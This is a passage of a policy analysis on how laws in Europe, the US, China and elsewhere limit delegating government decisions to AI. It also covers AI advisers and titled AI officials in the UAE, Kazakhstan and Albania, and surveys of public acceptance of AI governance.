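European law has concentrated on the delegation of decisions to machines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a pension. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards.

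Governments will usually rely on Article 22's exception for authorising laws. A parliament that wants software to decide pension claims can pass a statute allowing it, as long as it protects claimants' rights and interests. For governments, Article 22 therefore works more like a requirement that a legislature approve the delegation first than like a ban. The requirement is still useful because an agency cannot quietly delegate decisions by buying new software.

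The word "solely" could let an agency escape the rule by adding a token human to the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had used her data. SCHUFA replied that the details were a trade secret and that it only supplied information to the lender, which made the decision. The German court hearing her case found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

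The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the borrower would have no effective protection. The lender would lack the information to explain the score, and the agency would not have to explain it because it would not count as having made a decision.

The GDPR also applies to public authorities, so the same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that nearly always follows a fraud score. The ruling might therefore cover some cases where human control is nominal, but it sets no threshold. An office that follows the score 99% of the time probably relies on it strongly, while whether 70% is enough would be open to argument. The test concerns reliance, not accuracy, so it could also cover an official who follows a system because it is nearly always right. An office that met the test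 could keep using the score only if it fit one of the exceptions.

France has a stricter rule for some algorithms. In decision 2018-765 DC, of June 2018, its Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let agencies make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. It upheld that part of the law and set out conditions:

- The agency must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain its main features. If it cannot do so without revealing a secret that the law protects, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone.
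- People must be able to appeal to the agency, which cannot use only an algorithm to decide the appeal.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.
- The agency must understand the system well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it treated their case.

The Council concluded from the last condition that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. Most language models do not change their own parameters during use, so this rule might not exclude them. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can yet give a detailed account of how a large model reached a particular answer. Danaher expected governments to resist a rule limiting them to systems people can interpret. France has something close to such a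 rule, but it covers only decisions made without a human, so it does not apply when an official consults an opaque model and then decides.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, permits a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Software could therefore calculate a fee from a fixed formula, if a law authorised it. It could not decide by itself whether to ban a demonstration, because the police or local authority has to weigh several possible responses. This rule fits the accountability argument fairly well, since it keeps humans responsible for decisions the law leaves to their judgement. It may become less convenient as AI improves, because current systems can help with judgement in ways older software could not.

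Italy reserves more decisions for humans than Germany does. Article 14 of its Law 132 of 2025 allows public administrations to use AI only to support their decisions, and makes the person who decides solely responsible for the result. This formally rules out delegation, but the law does not specify how closely an official must examine the system's output. An official who approves 200 recommendations a day with little scrutiny could therefore satisfy a literal reading of the article.

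American states have also begun to write laws that reserve some decisions for people. Alongside his personhood bill, Maynard proposed a measure that would have required human oversight of any high-risk decision by an Oklahoma state agency and annual reports on how the state used AI, as described in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). This measure would have changed government practice much more than a declaration that software is not a person. Like the personhood bill, it passed the House and stalled in the Senate. Oklahoma did enact a law that forbids public schools to use AI as the "primary basis" for grading or for deciding whether a pupil moves up a year, according to High Plains Public Radio.

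Nearly all of these rules concern decisions about identifiable people. If a Cabinet let an AI system choose next year's tax rate, Article 22 and Section 35a would not normally apply, because the decision would not be about an individual. Constitutions and parliamentary procedure still require humans to adopt the budget, but not to work out its contents themselves.

### Courts, elections and national security

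Legislatures reserve judging for humans more often than any other public function. Article 15 of the Italian law requires a judge to make every decision about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Courts can still use AI to help with research or scheduling.

China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in an opinion of December 2022. Under the opinion, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes, and its output can serve only as a reference. Judges remain responsible for their rulings, and users can stop using the AI tools at any time. The opinion also promotes AI throughout the court system and sets development targets for 2025 and 2030. Because it is guidance to lower courts and not a statute, the Supreme People's Court could presumably revise it without a legislative vote. Still, it shows that limits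 of this kind are not confined to democracies. A state does not obviously give up much by keeping human judges, and two rivals can both do so for domestic reasons.

The EU's AI Act is unusual among these laws in regulating advice to judges. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. The category also covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but not tools that only organise a campaign out of voters' view. High-risk systems are allowed, but they carry duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision. A court could therefore use an AI adviser if the court and the supplier met those duties. An AI system that advised a prime minister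 on foreign policy would not fall into this category.

The gaps are widest where competition between states is strongest. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The GDPR also excludes national security, which lies outside EU law. A separate directive on police data restricts purely automated decisions that harm people, but it too lets national law authorise them. Other rules cover weapons, but the main European limits on AI in government leave out most of the work in which a state that restricts AI would be hurt by a rival's faster decisions. These laws could therefore last for years without showing whether such limits can survive competition between states.

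### Bans on tools and internal rules

A bill in the US Senate, S. 5057, would prohibit "certain" AI models throughout the federal government. It was introduced on July 21, 2026, and referred to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, according to PolicySoup's *Prohibit the use of certain artificial intelligence models across the Federal Government* (2026). The title does not name the models, and the bill's importance depends on which ones it covers. A ban on a few suppliers would leave agencies free to get the same advice from others, so it would not limit how much of the government's work AI could do.

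Arizona's legislature went further on elections in 2023, passing a bill to keep AI out of every machine or device used in them, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, *SB 1565*. Bloomberg Law traced the bill to discredited claims of mass fraud in the 2020 election. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it because she thought it addressed a problem that did not exist. The bill shows that a legislature can pass a sweeping ban for a bad reason, so limits on AI are not always evidence of careful thought.

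Greece plans to add a clause on AI to its constitution. The clause would be harder to repeal than a statute, but it will also take longer to adopt. Under Article 110 of the constitution, one parliament must agree that a provision needs revision, and the next parliament, formed after a general election, decides on the change. The clause cannot bind anyone before that election, and its wording could still change. Its effect will depend largely on whether it names particular decisions or only sets out a principle for courts to interpret.

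Governments can change their internal rules on AI quickly. Ireland's 2025 guidelines on AI in the public service include human oversight among their principles. Guidelines like these can cover everyday questions that statutes don't, such as whether an official may use a chatbot to draft a briefing for a minister. They usually bind staff through ordinary workplace discipline and give citizens no new right to sue.

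International competition has already entered the argument over American state laws on AI. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI, arguing that letting them add their own rules was too risky in the race with China, High Plains Public Radio reported. In the order, he threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal grants. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it had carried out either threat, and several states had passed new AI laws. Maynard did not think the order affected his bills, since none of them regulated business. The order puts competitive pressure on AI limits in general, but Trump was concerned about the AI industry, and banning AI office-holders or requiring human oversight in state agencies would not obviously slow it down.

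### Penalties and compliance

Legal texts show what officials may do, and often what happens if somebody challenges a breach, but not whether officials comply. Under the Oklahoma schools law, a teacher who glances at an AI system's grade and copies it down has probably broken the rule, but the grade looks the same as one the teacher worked out. An inspector would need to know how long officials spent on each file, how often they rejected a recommendation and whether they caught the bad ones to judge whether human control was real. Few of these laws require anyone to publish such figures.

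Enforcement also depends on somebody complaining, as with SKAI's board seat. The SCHUFA case reached the Court because a borrower wanted to know why she had a poor score, but when a president uses an AI adviser, there may be no individual with a file to ask for. Even when a case comes up, officials can read the same law differently, as the secretary of state and the city clerk did in Wyoming.

The penalties are mostly mild for governments. A company that breaches Article 22 of the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether to fine public authorities, and Germany generally does not. In France and Germany, a person can ask a court to annul an unlawful automated decision, but an agency might accept losing a few cases if automation saves it enough money. In the table below, "role left open" means a role that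 the instrument itself does not bar, though another law might.

| Instrument | Role barred | Role left open | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho Code § 5-346 | None by name; denies AI personhood | Advice, drafting, delegation | None in the text | In force since 2022 |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | Possibly posts open only to a "person" | Advice, drafting, delegation | None in the text | In force since April 2023 |
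| Utah § 63G-32-102 | None by name; public bodies may not recognise AI as a person | Advice, drafting, delegation | None in the text | In force since May 2024; challenged in court |
| Tennessee HB 849 / SB 837 | Possibly posts open only to a "person" | Advice, drafting, delegation | None in the official summary | Enacted April 2026 |
| Oklahoma HB 3545 | High-risk agency decisions without human oversight | Advice, drafting | None reported | Passed the House; stalled in the Senate |
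| Oklahoma HB 3546 | None by name; would deny AI personhood | Advice, drafting, delegation | None reported | Passed the House 94–2; stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio HB 469 | Company officer, director or manager; public posts unclear | Advice, with a duty of oversight | Appointment void; liability for harm | In House committee |
| Missouri HB 1769 | Company officer, director or manager; public posts not named | Advice, with a duty of oversight | Appointment void; liability for harm | Not enacted by September 2026 |
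| Wyoming election law | Candidate who is not a qualified elector | Advice to a human candidate or official | Rejection of the application | In force; Miller's challenge continued in June 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Delegation of significant decisions about individuals, with exceptions | Advice, unless the decision draws strongly on it | Fines, but countries may exempt public bodies | Applies since 2018 |
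| French decision 2018-765 DC | Self-revising algorithm as the sole basis of an individual decision | Advice; explainable algorithms under conditions | A court can annul the decision | Binding since 2018 |
| German Administrative Procedure Act, § 35a | Full automation where the authority has discretion | Advice; automation of fixed rules if a law allows it | A court can annul the decision | In force since 2017 |
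| Italian Law 132/2025 | Delegation in administration and judging | Advice and support | None specific to these articles | In force since October 2025 |
| Chinese Supreme People's Court opinion | AI deciding cases in place of a judge | Output as a reference for judges | None specific | Issued December 2022 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk category for justice and elections | None; sets conditions | Advice to judges under those conditions | Fines, but countries may exempt public bodies | In force; high-risk duties phased in |
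| US Senate bill S. 5057 | "Certain" models in any federal role | The same roles with other models | None in the title | In committee since July 2026 |

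## Governments that have given AI a seat, a vote or a title

The United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Albania have each added an AI system to a body that previously had only human members. The UAE made one an adviser to its Cabinet, Kazakhstan gave one a vote on the board of its state wealth fund, and Albania calls one a minister. These titles don't reliably show how much power the systems have. The UAE describes its system only as an advisory member, but it has the most ambitious plans of the three for delegating to AI. Albania's Constitutional Court has found that the country's AI minister does not hold an office.

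### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an "advisory member" of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council, a smaller group of ministers, and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Its tasks are to analyse these bodies' decisions in real time, give technical advice and make their policies more efficient, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*.

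The announcement does not mention a vote, but the number of seats matters. If the same system advises the Cabinet on a housing policy and then advises the board that builds the houses, any weakness in its advice will affect both, and a minister who asks the board for a second opinion might get the same mistake back.

In April 2026 the government set a much larger target of having half of "government work sectors, services and operations" use agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. The purpose is "more autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council as Ministerial Council*. The government put a smaller group of ministers, the Ministerial Development Council, in charge of expanding AI and renamed it the Ministerial Council for Artificial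 Intelligence and Development. The council also reviews policies and laws from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the Cabinet.

Half of government could mean very different things, since a ministry might meet the target by adding an agent that books appointments or by letting one refuse licences. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, a Middle East AI News newsletter article with a notice that AI helped to write it, reports that the government will judge ministers on the speed and quality of their AI adoption. If that is right, ministers may have a personal reason to choose the bolder option, because insisting on a slow human check could lower their rating.

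The Cabinet launched its 32 specialised AI advisers in September 2026. They estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each item before the Cabinet and recommend what to do. They use only an approved set of sources, so whoever approves the sources has some influence over the advice. At the same meeting, ministers approved a system "to issue Cabinet decisions", with support from agentic AI, to keep work uninterrupted and speed up decisions, the Dubai Media Office reported.

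This system is the closest any of the three countries has come to delegation at the top of government. It may be less dramatic than it sounds, since "issue" could mean that software formats and circulates decisions ministers have already made. It could also mean that ministers approve AI-written decisions in batches between meetings. The official description mentions a "governed framework" but doesn't specify which the Cabinet means. The important question is whether a decision could take effect before any minister had read it.

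Formally, ministers still make the Cabinet's decisions. The government's announcements describe what the advisers will do but give no figures on how often ministers have followed or rejected their recommendations, so there is no way to tell whether humans are in control only in name. The announcements also mention no objections, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the UAE has no opposition parties and a government media office has little reason to publicise critics.

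### Kazakhstan's voting director

Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh state wealth fund, controls the country's national companies and is wholly owned by the government. On October 2, 2025, it presented SKAI, an AI system, to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), cites no law that would allow this. The financial regulator later confirmed that directors must be human, which implies that SKAI never had a valid vote.

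SKAI's vote would rarely have changed a decision anyway. The board has seven members, including SKAI, the prime minister, the head of the fund's management and three foreign directors, according to Fergana News. If the board decides by simple majority and everyone votes, SKAI can change the result only when the six humans split three to three. Its early votes nearly always matched the humans' votes, so there is no sign that it ever decided the outcome.

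*Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI can vote on the fund's strategy, finances and governance. At its first meeting, though, its recorded contribution was to give the board figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, 75% more than a year earlier. The official account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), does not record a vote.

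The contract figures in that account look wrong. It lists 7,227 contracts for the nine months, up from 414 a year earlier, although the number of suppliers fell from 516 to 497. A misprint or a change in counting is more likely than a real seventeenfold rise. SKAI or whoever wrote up the meeting could have made the mistake. Either way, a board that gets its figures from an AI system still needs someone to check them.

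SKAI's claim to be independent is also doubtful. Companies appoint independent directors so that someone without ties to management can challenge it. SKAI draws on the board's decisions since 2008 and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write SKAI's prompts and that the public would never find out what they were. A human director who disliked an instruction from management could resign in protest, while a system that learned from 17 years of board decisions seems more likely to recommend what the board has usually done.

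Besides the minority shareholders who wrote to the regulator, the appointment's critics included IT specialists who told Fergana News that it was a publicity stunt. One of them still thought SKAI could be useful with well-organised training data. The fund could keep any benefits by making SKAI an adviser. International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, took this approach in 2024 when it gave an AI system a non-voting observer seat on its board.

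### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister who would end corruption in public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. Diella had already been an AI assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, for several months. Rama argued that technology has no friends and can't be won over with a coffee, which he thought an advantage in a small country where officials and bidders are often cousins.

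President Bajram Begaj's decrees, more cautious than the publicity, appointed Rama and his ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The press reasonably took this to be a new part of the government, and Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* called it a virtual ministry. When the avatar addressed parliament, it had to use Rama's speaking time, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026) reported that opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate.

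#### The constitutional case

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to remove Diella from the decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. On October 8, 2026, the court rejected their request by a majority.

The court considered and rejected three grounds for hearing the case, according to the announcement in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). The court can review general rules, but the wording about Diella was addressed only to the prime minister. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the members of parliament could not show that they were a party to such a dispute. It can also check whether somebody is eligible for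 a constitutional office, but in its view Diella did not hold one.

The court published its full reasons on November 9. It described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the Cabinet, according to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026). *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to Diella.

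The opposition argued that Diella could not be a minister because it was not human. The court agreed that it was not a minister and concluded that there was no appointment to review. Kazakhstan's regulator started from the same fact about SKAI and reached a result much less convenient for the government. An eligibility rule can therefore remove an AI system from a post, or let it keep its title because it never held the post.

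Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented, arguing that the court should have examined the substance of the case because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought the government could not excuse the title as a matter of image, since it conflicts with the laws on how the Cabinet and the administration work. They seem to have the stronger argument about the purpose of the rules, which is to let the public know who governs. But the majority has a good argument about power, since a title that transfers no authority does less harm than one that does.

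The ruling also set conditions for AI in public administration. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to officials. Agencies need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if somebody may have tampered with its data. The responsible official cannot use the technology as an excuse, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

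If later courts apply these conditions, the opposition will have gained a fairly broad limit on delegation despite losing its case. But the court set them out after declining to examine the merits, so a later court might treat them only as guidance. One judge who supported the result warned that the majority had ruled on questions nobody had raised, which could make it harder for others to bring those questions to court later. Parliament would also have to write most of the legal framework that the court wants. In a paper published before the ruling, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil society organisations, found that the country's existing instruments offered technical guidance on AI but no clear duties or system of oversight.

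#### What Diella does

Enio Kaso, the official who built Diella, said in a WBUR radio interview, *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), that in procurement it would draft contract terms, help set the criteria bidders must meet and estimate the maximum price. He emphasised that the human who accepts a suggestion would remain responsible. Rama has also denied that he is delegating final decisions.

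On paper, that makes Diella an AI adviser. It could still have a lot of influence, because the conditions of a tender often determine who can win it. For example, an official might accept a routine-looking requirement for five similar projects in the past three years, and then have only two qualified companies to choose from.

By November 2026 most of the visible results were on e-Albania, where a citizen could order 19 services with a single voice command, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*. The Cabinet's website listed 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents for Diella by September 2025, according to JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. A video message from the avatar in November 2026 gave totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*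 reported.

None of these figures concerns a tender. Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement that month, in which AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer have to gather paperwork for every bid. The model will first appear in next year's budget, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella. More than a year after Rama presented an AI minister for procurement, much of the procurement work was still at the planning stage. The government's supporters and the press went on calling Diella a minister after the ruling.

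#### The actor and the agency

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government in early 2026. She had signed a contract for the e-Albania assistant, but says nobody asked her about using them for a minister. The defendants include the Cabinet, Rama and the state agency that built Diella, and she asked the court to suspend the virtual minister until its final judgment, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government called the lawsuit meaningless.

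Bisha is seeking €1 million and says that people harass her online and in the street. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported that the Administrative Court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed. A victory for Bisha would protect people from governments using their identity, but it would hardly limit AI in politics, because Rama could give the same software another face.

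The corruption inquiry matters more for the argument that AI makes government cleaner. The National Agency for Information Society built Diella, and anti-corruption prosecutors put its director and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect the agency's leadership of steering contracts to friendly companies and using threats to keep competitors out, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, relaying El País, reported an allegation in the same case that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to force him out of a tender.

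These allegations are about people and don't show that anyone has tampered with Diella. But they do weaken Rama's argument about cousins, because the officials who choose Diella's data and write its instructions have relatives, even though the software has none. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power if the system introducing it lacks integrity. Rama has joked that Diella is his daughter and "very loyal to her father", but loyalty to the prime minister would be a serious defect in a system that checks the government's own contracts.

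### Advisory councils and candidates

Bulgaria added an advisory council of AI systems in 2026. If the council only advises, as its name suggests, it leaves decisions to humans, as the UAE's Cabinet advisers do.

Candidates have also offered AI to voters directly, with little success. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI guide policy, and came third with about 4,000 votes. Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British parliament in Brighton in 2024 as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that discussed policy with residents, and got 179 votes. Victor Miller, who had hoped to run for mayor of Cheyenne through his chatbot, lost that race the same year. In each case the legal candidate was a human who would have held the office himself and promised to follow the AI's advice.

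A small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, named an AI system as its leader in September 2025, after the party failed to win seats and its founder resigned. A doctoral student, Koki Okumura, became the system's human assistant. The party said the AI would help decide how to share out resources but would not dictate members' political activities. Parties can often choose their leaders under their own rules, so they can easily try the idea, though leading a party with no seats gives an AI very little public power.

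### How much these systems decide

None of these cases clearly involves delegation. SKAI took part in decisions, but six humans voted alongside it. Diella prepares documents and suggests terms for an official to accept. The UAE's plans go furthest, but the government has announced a target without showing which decisions its AI agents now make.

| System | Title | Power in law | Who decides | Record by late 2026 | Main objection |
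|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE National AI System and Cabinet advisers | Advisory member; adviser | Advice, with no vote mentioned | Ministers | No figures on advice followed or rejected | None reported |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Independent director with a vote | None as a director, on the regulator's reading | Human directors | Six meetings by early January 2026, nearly always in favour | Only natural persons may sit on the board |
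| Diella, Albania | Minister of State for AI | None of its own; the prime minister is responsible | Officials who accept its suggestions | Millions of interactions on e-Albania; procurement system still to come | A minister must be a human who can answer for decisions |

All three governments wanted people to know about these systems, so the systems are poor evidence of how much governments use AI. A benefits office that starts approving whatever its software recommends would have no reason to announce it, and might delegate more than Albania's Cabinet does without appearing in any list of AI politicians.

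A minister's public position on AI can reveal little about how government uses it. Some UK ministers say they use no chatbots for ministerial business. Others have used them. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, according to records the government released in 2025. The ministers who say they use no chatbots are describing personal habits, which they can change without telling anyone. Their statements do not stop the rest of the department from using AI, so a minister who avoids chatbots may still read briefings that officials drafted with one.

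The cases are better evidence of how institutions react. They show that a government can give AI a prominent title without first changing the law, and that an opposition party or shareholders' association is likely to challenge the move where it is free to do so. The two challenges had different outcomes, and they are too few to predict how other courts would rule. The cases also cannot show whether AI improves decisions. Testing that in Albania would require comparing prices, numbers of bidders and proven fraud in tenders with and without Diella, which the government's totals for e-Albania do not do.

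### The reasons governments gave

No government justified its system by pointing to a rival whose leaders rely on AI. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of preparing for the coming decades and of faster, more accurate decisions. Samruk-Kazyna promised transparency and better-informed directors, and Rama promised honest tenders.

These governments were still comparing themselves with other countries. The UAE's announcement of its Cabinet advisers also listed the country's high positions in international technology rankings, and Samruk-Kazyna advertised SKAI as the first of its kind in the region. Tokayev wants Kazakhstan to become a digital country within three years. SKAI appeared less than a month after Diella became a minister in Albania, and Polovinko suggested it might be partly a nod to that country. Governments can win this kind of competition for prestige just by giving an AI a title. If a law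 barred AI directors or ministers, such a government would lose little beyond the publicity.

Rama has come closest to an argument from competition. At a forum on innovation, he called the speed of technological change a blessing for countries like Albania because it lets them make great leaps, according to *Forumi i Dytë i Inovacionit, zhvillimi i Inteligjencës Artificiale dhe transformimi teknologjik*, a transcript from the government's media agency, MIA. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said that restricting or banning AI was no solution and that Albania had chosen to accelerate, Gazeta Shqip's *Qëndrimi për IA në OKB, Rama* reported. He wanted people who bear responsibility to have better intelligence, which supports using AI for advice but doesn't support delegating decisions to it.

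The most direct foreign pressure on Albania comes from the European Union, which it hopes to join by 2030. The EU wants progress against corruption, and Rama's supporters present Diella, his AI minister, as a way to provide it. The hope of joining encouraged Rama to appoint Diella, but membership would also bring Albania under the GDPR and the AI Act, which limit what its agencies may delegate to AI.

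## What citizens and politicians say they would accept

About a third of people in recent international surveys think AI could make better decisions than their elected representatives, but very few want AI to make those decisions. The ninth round of Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions run by a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. In that round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. But when asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them.

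The 3.7% figure doesn't show much hostility to machines in particular, because only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them. Another question gives better evidence of resistance to AI. When the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never decide criminal sentences. These people seem to share Danaher's view that good results alone don't make a procedure legitimate, so more capable AI might not change their minds.

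Participants were more willing to delegate when the question made delegation sound routine. Given a choice between a longer meeting in person and an AI that quickly applied existing rules, a third (33.0%) chose the AI. About nine times as many people accepted this option as wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, although both would settle the matter without a human. The wish to avoid a long meeting probably explains part of the difference.

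The participants don't represent the world's population. The organisers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports a similar result from an earlier round of 1,052 people in 68 countries, 38% of whom said AI could decide better than government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, gives 58% for nearly the same statement. This may be a mix-up, because 58% is also the share of people in the earlier round who trusted their chatbot to act in their interests.

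### Seats in parliament

Support looks much higher in the best-known European survey on the subject, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*. In January 2021, the Spanish university asked 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to their data "to maximise your interests". Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, though only 16% were strongly in favour.

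The question combined several proposals, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes. Having fewer politicians can be popular by itself, as in September 2020, when about 70% of Italian voters backed cutting their parliament by more than a third. The question also assumed that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests, which is one of the main things a sceptic would doubt. It offered no "don't know" option, although other questions in the same survey did. If the national samples were about equal, roughly 2,300 Europeans took part, so the margin of error would be about two points either way and 51% would not be a clear majority.

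The university's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, left out that the algorithm would take only some of the seats.

Two years earlier, the university had found that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). The 2019 and 2021 questions differed too much to show that support doubled in two years. The first covered policy decisions in general, while the second left most politicians in place, and respondents were told that the algorithm would help them.

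A similar question produced a similar result in Russia. Between April 20 and May 8, 2026, the recruitment company SuperJob surveyed 1,600 economically active adults, a group that excludes pensioners and others outside the workforce. According to CNews' *Каждый второй россиянин готов заменить госслужащих на ИИ* (2026), 54% favoured giving some seats in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, to an AI system that would analyse data about voters to defend their interests, and 55% liked the idea of AI doing the work of government officials.

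### Advice, shared decisions and delegation

Experiments can separate the effect of AI's role from the effect of a leading question. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, compared three arrangements in an online experiment with 572 people in Germany. EU politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or the two decided together. Participants then rated three kinds of legitimacy:

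- Input legitimacy is whether citizens can influence the decision.
- Throughput legitimacy is whether the process is fair and understandable.
- Output legitimacy is whether the decision produces good results.

Participants thought citizens had the most influence when politicians decided alone. They rated politicians and AI deciding together about as highly as politicians alone on process and results, but tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. These results suggest a government could add an AI adviser without losing much legitimacy, though it would have to reassure citizens that they still had influence. The experiment cannot show whether people would feel the same if politicians always followed the adviser's recommendations.

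*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which more than 60% of the sample approved of giving politicians 75% of the weight in a decision and AI 25%. It is unclear what 25% would mean in a Cabinet. A vote like SKAI's would rarely change the outcome, while an AI adviser with no vote could have more influence if it chose which options the ministers saw.

Support also depends on the task. Apolitical reported that in a 2024 IE University survey, 79% of Europeans were comfortable with AI helping people find jobs and 77% supported using it to manage city traffic. They were more cautious about AI deciding who qualifies for welfare. Three in four supported AI in police and military operations, with facial recognition as an example, even though these institutions are the strongest candidates for limits under the coup argument. Recognising faces is a much smaller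 role for AI than deciding whom to arrest, but the result suggests that voters may not demand limits where the danger of abuse is greatest.

### Trust in politicians and differences between countries

Part of AI's appeal seems to come from low trust in politicians. In the earlier Global Dialogues round, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials. The comparison is not entirely fair, since officials have to make decisions, such as raising taxes, that a chatbot helping with a cover letter does not. Only 34.6% trusted AI companies, according to Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director. Some participants therefore trusted their chatbot more than the company that controls it, and their trust might fall if that company won a contract to advise the Cabinet.

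Distrust of politicians could also make people suspicious of the AI that politicians use. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a study that found "trust transfer" between political leaders, local government and government AI systems. A voter tired of corruption may like the idea of an incorruptible machine, then lose interest on learning that the same politicians will buy and run it. Some of SuperJob's respondents raised this objection, and one predicted that new officials with access to the settings would replace the old ones.

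Support for giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm varies widely between countries. In IE University's 2021 survey, it was 75% in China, 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, but 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. National samples averaged about 250 people, so each figure could easily be off by six points, but the 35-point gap between Spain and Britain is far larger than that. Distrust of politicians probably doesn't fully explain the differences between countries, since surveys usually find high trust in government in China, though people there may not feel free to answer honestly.

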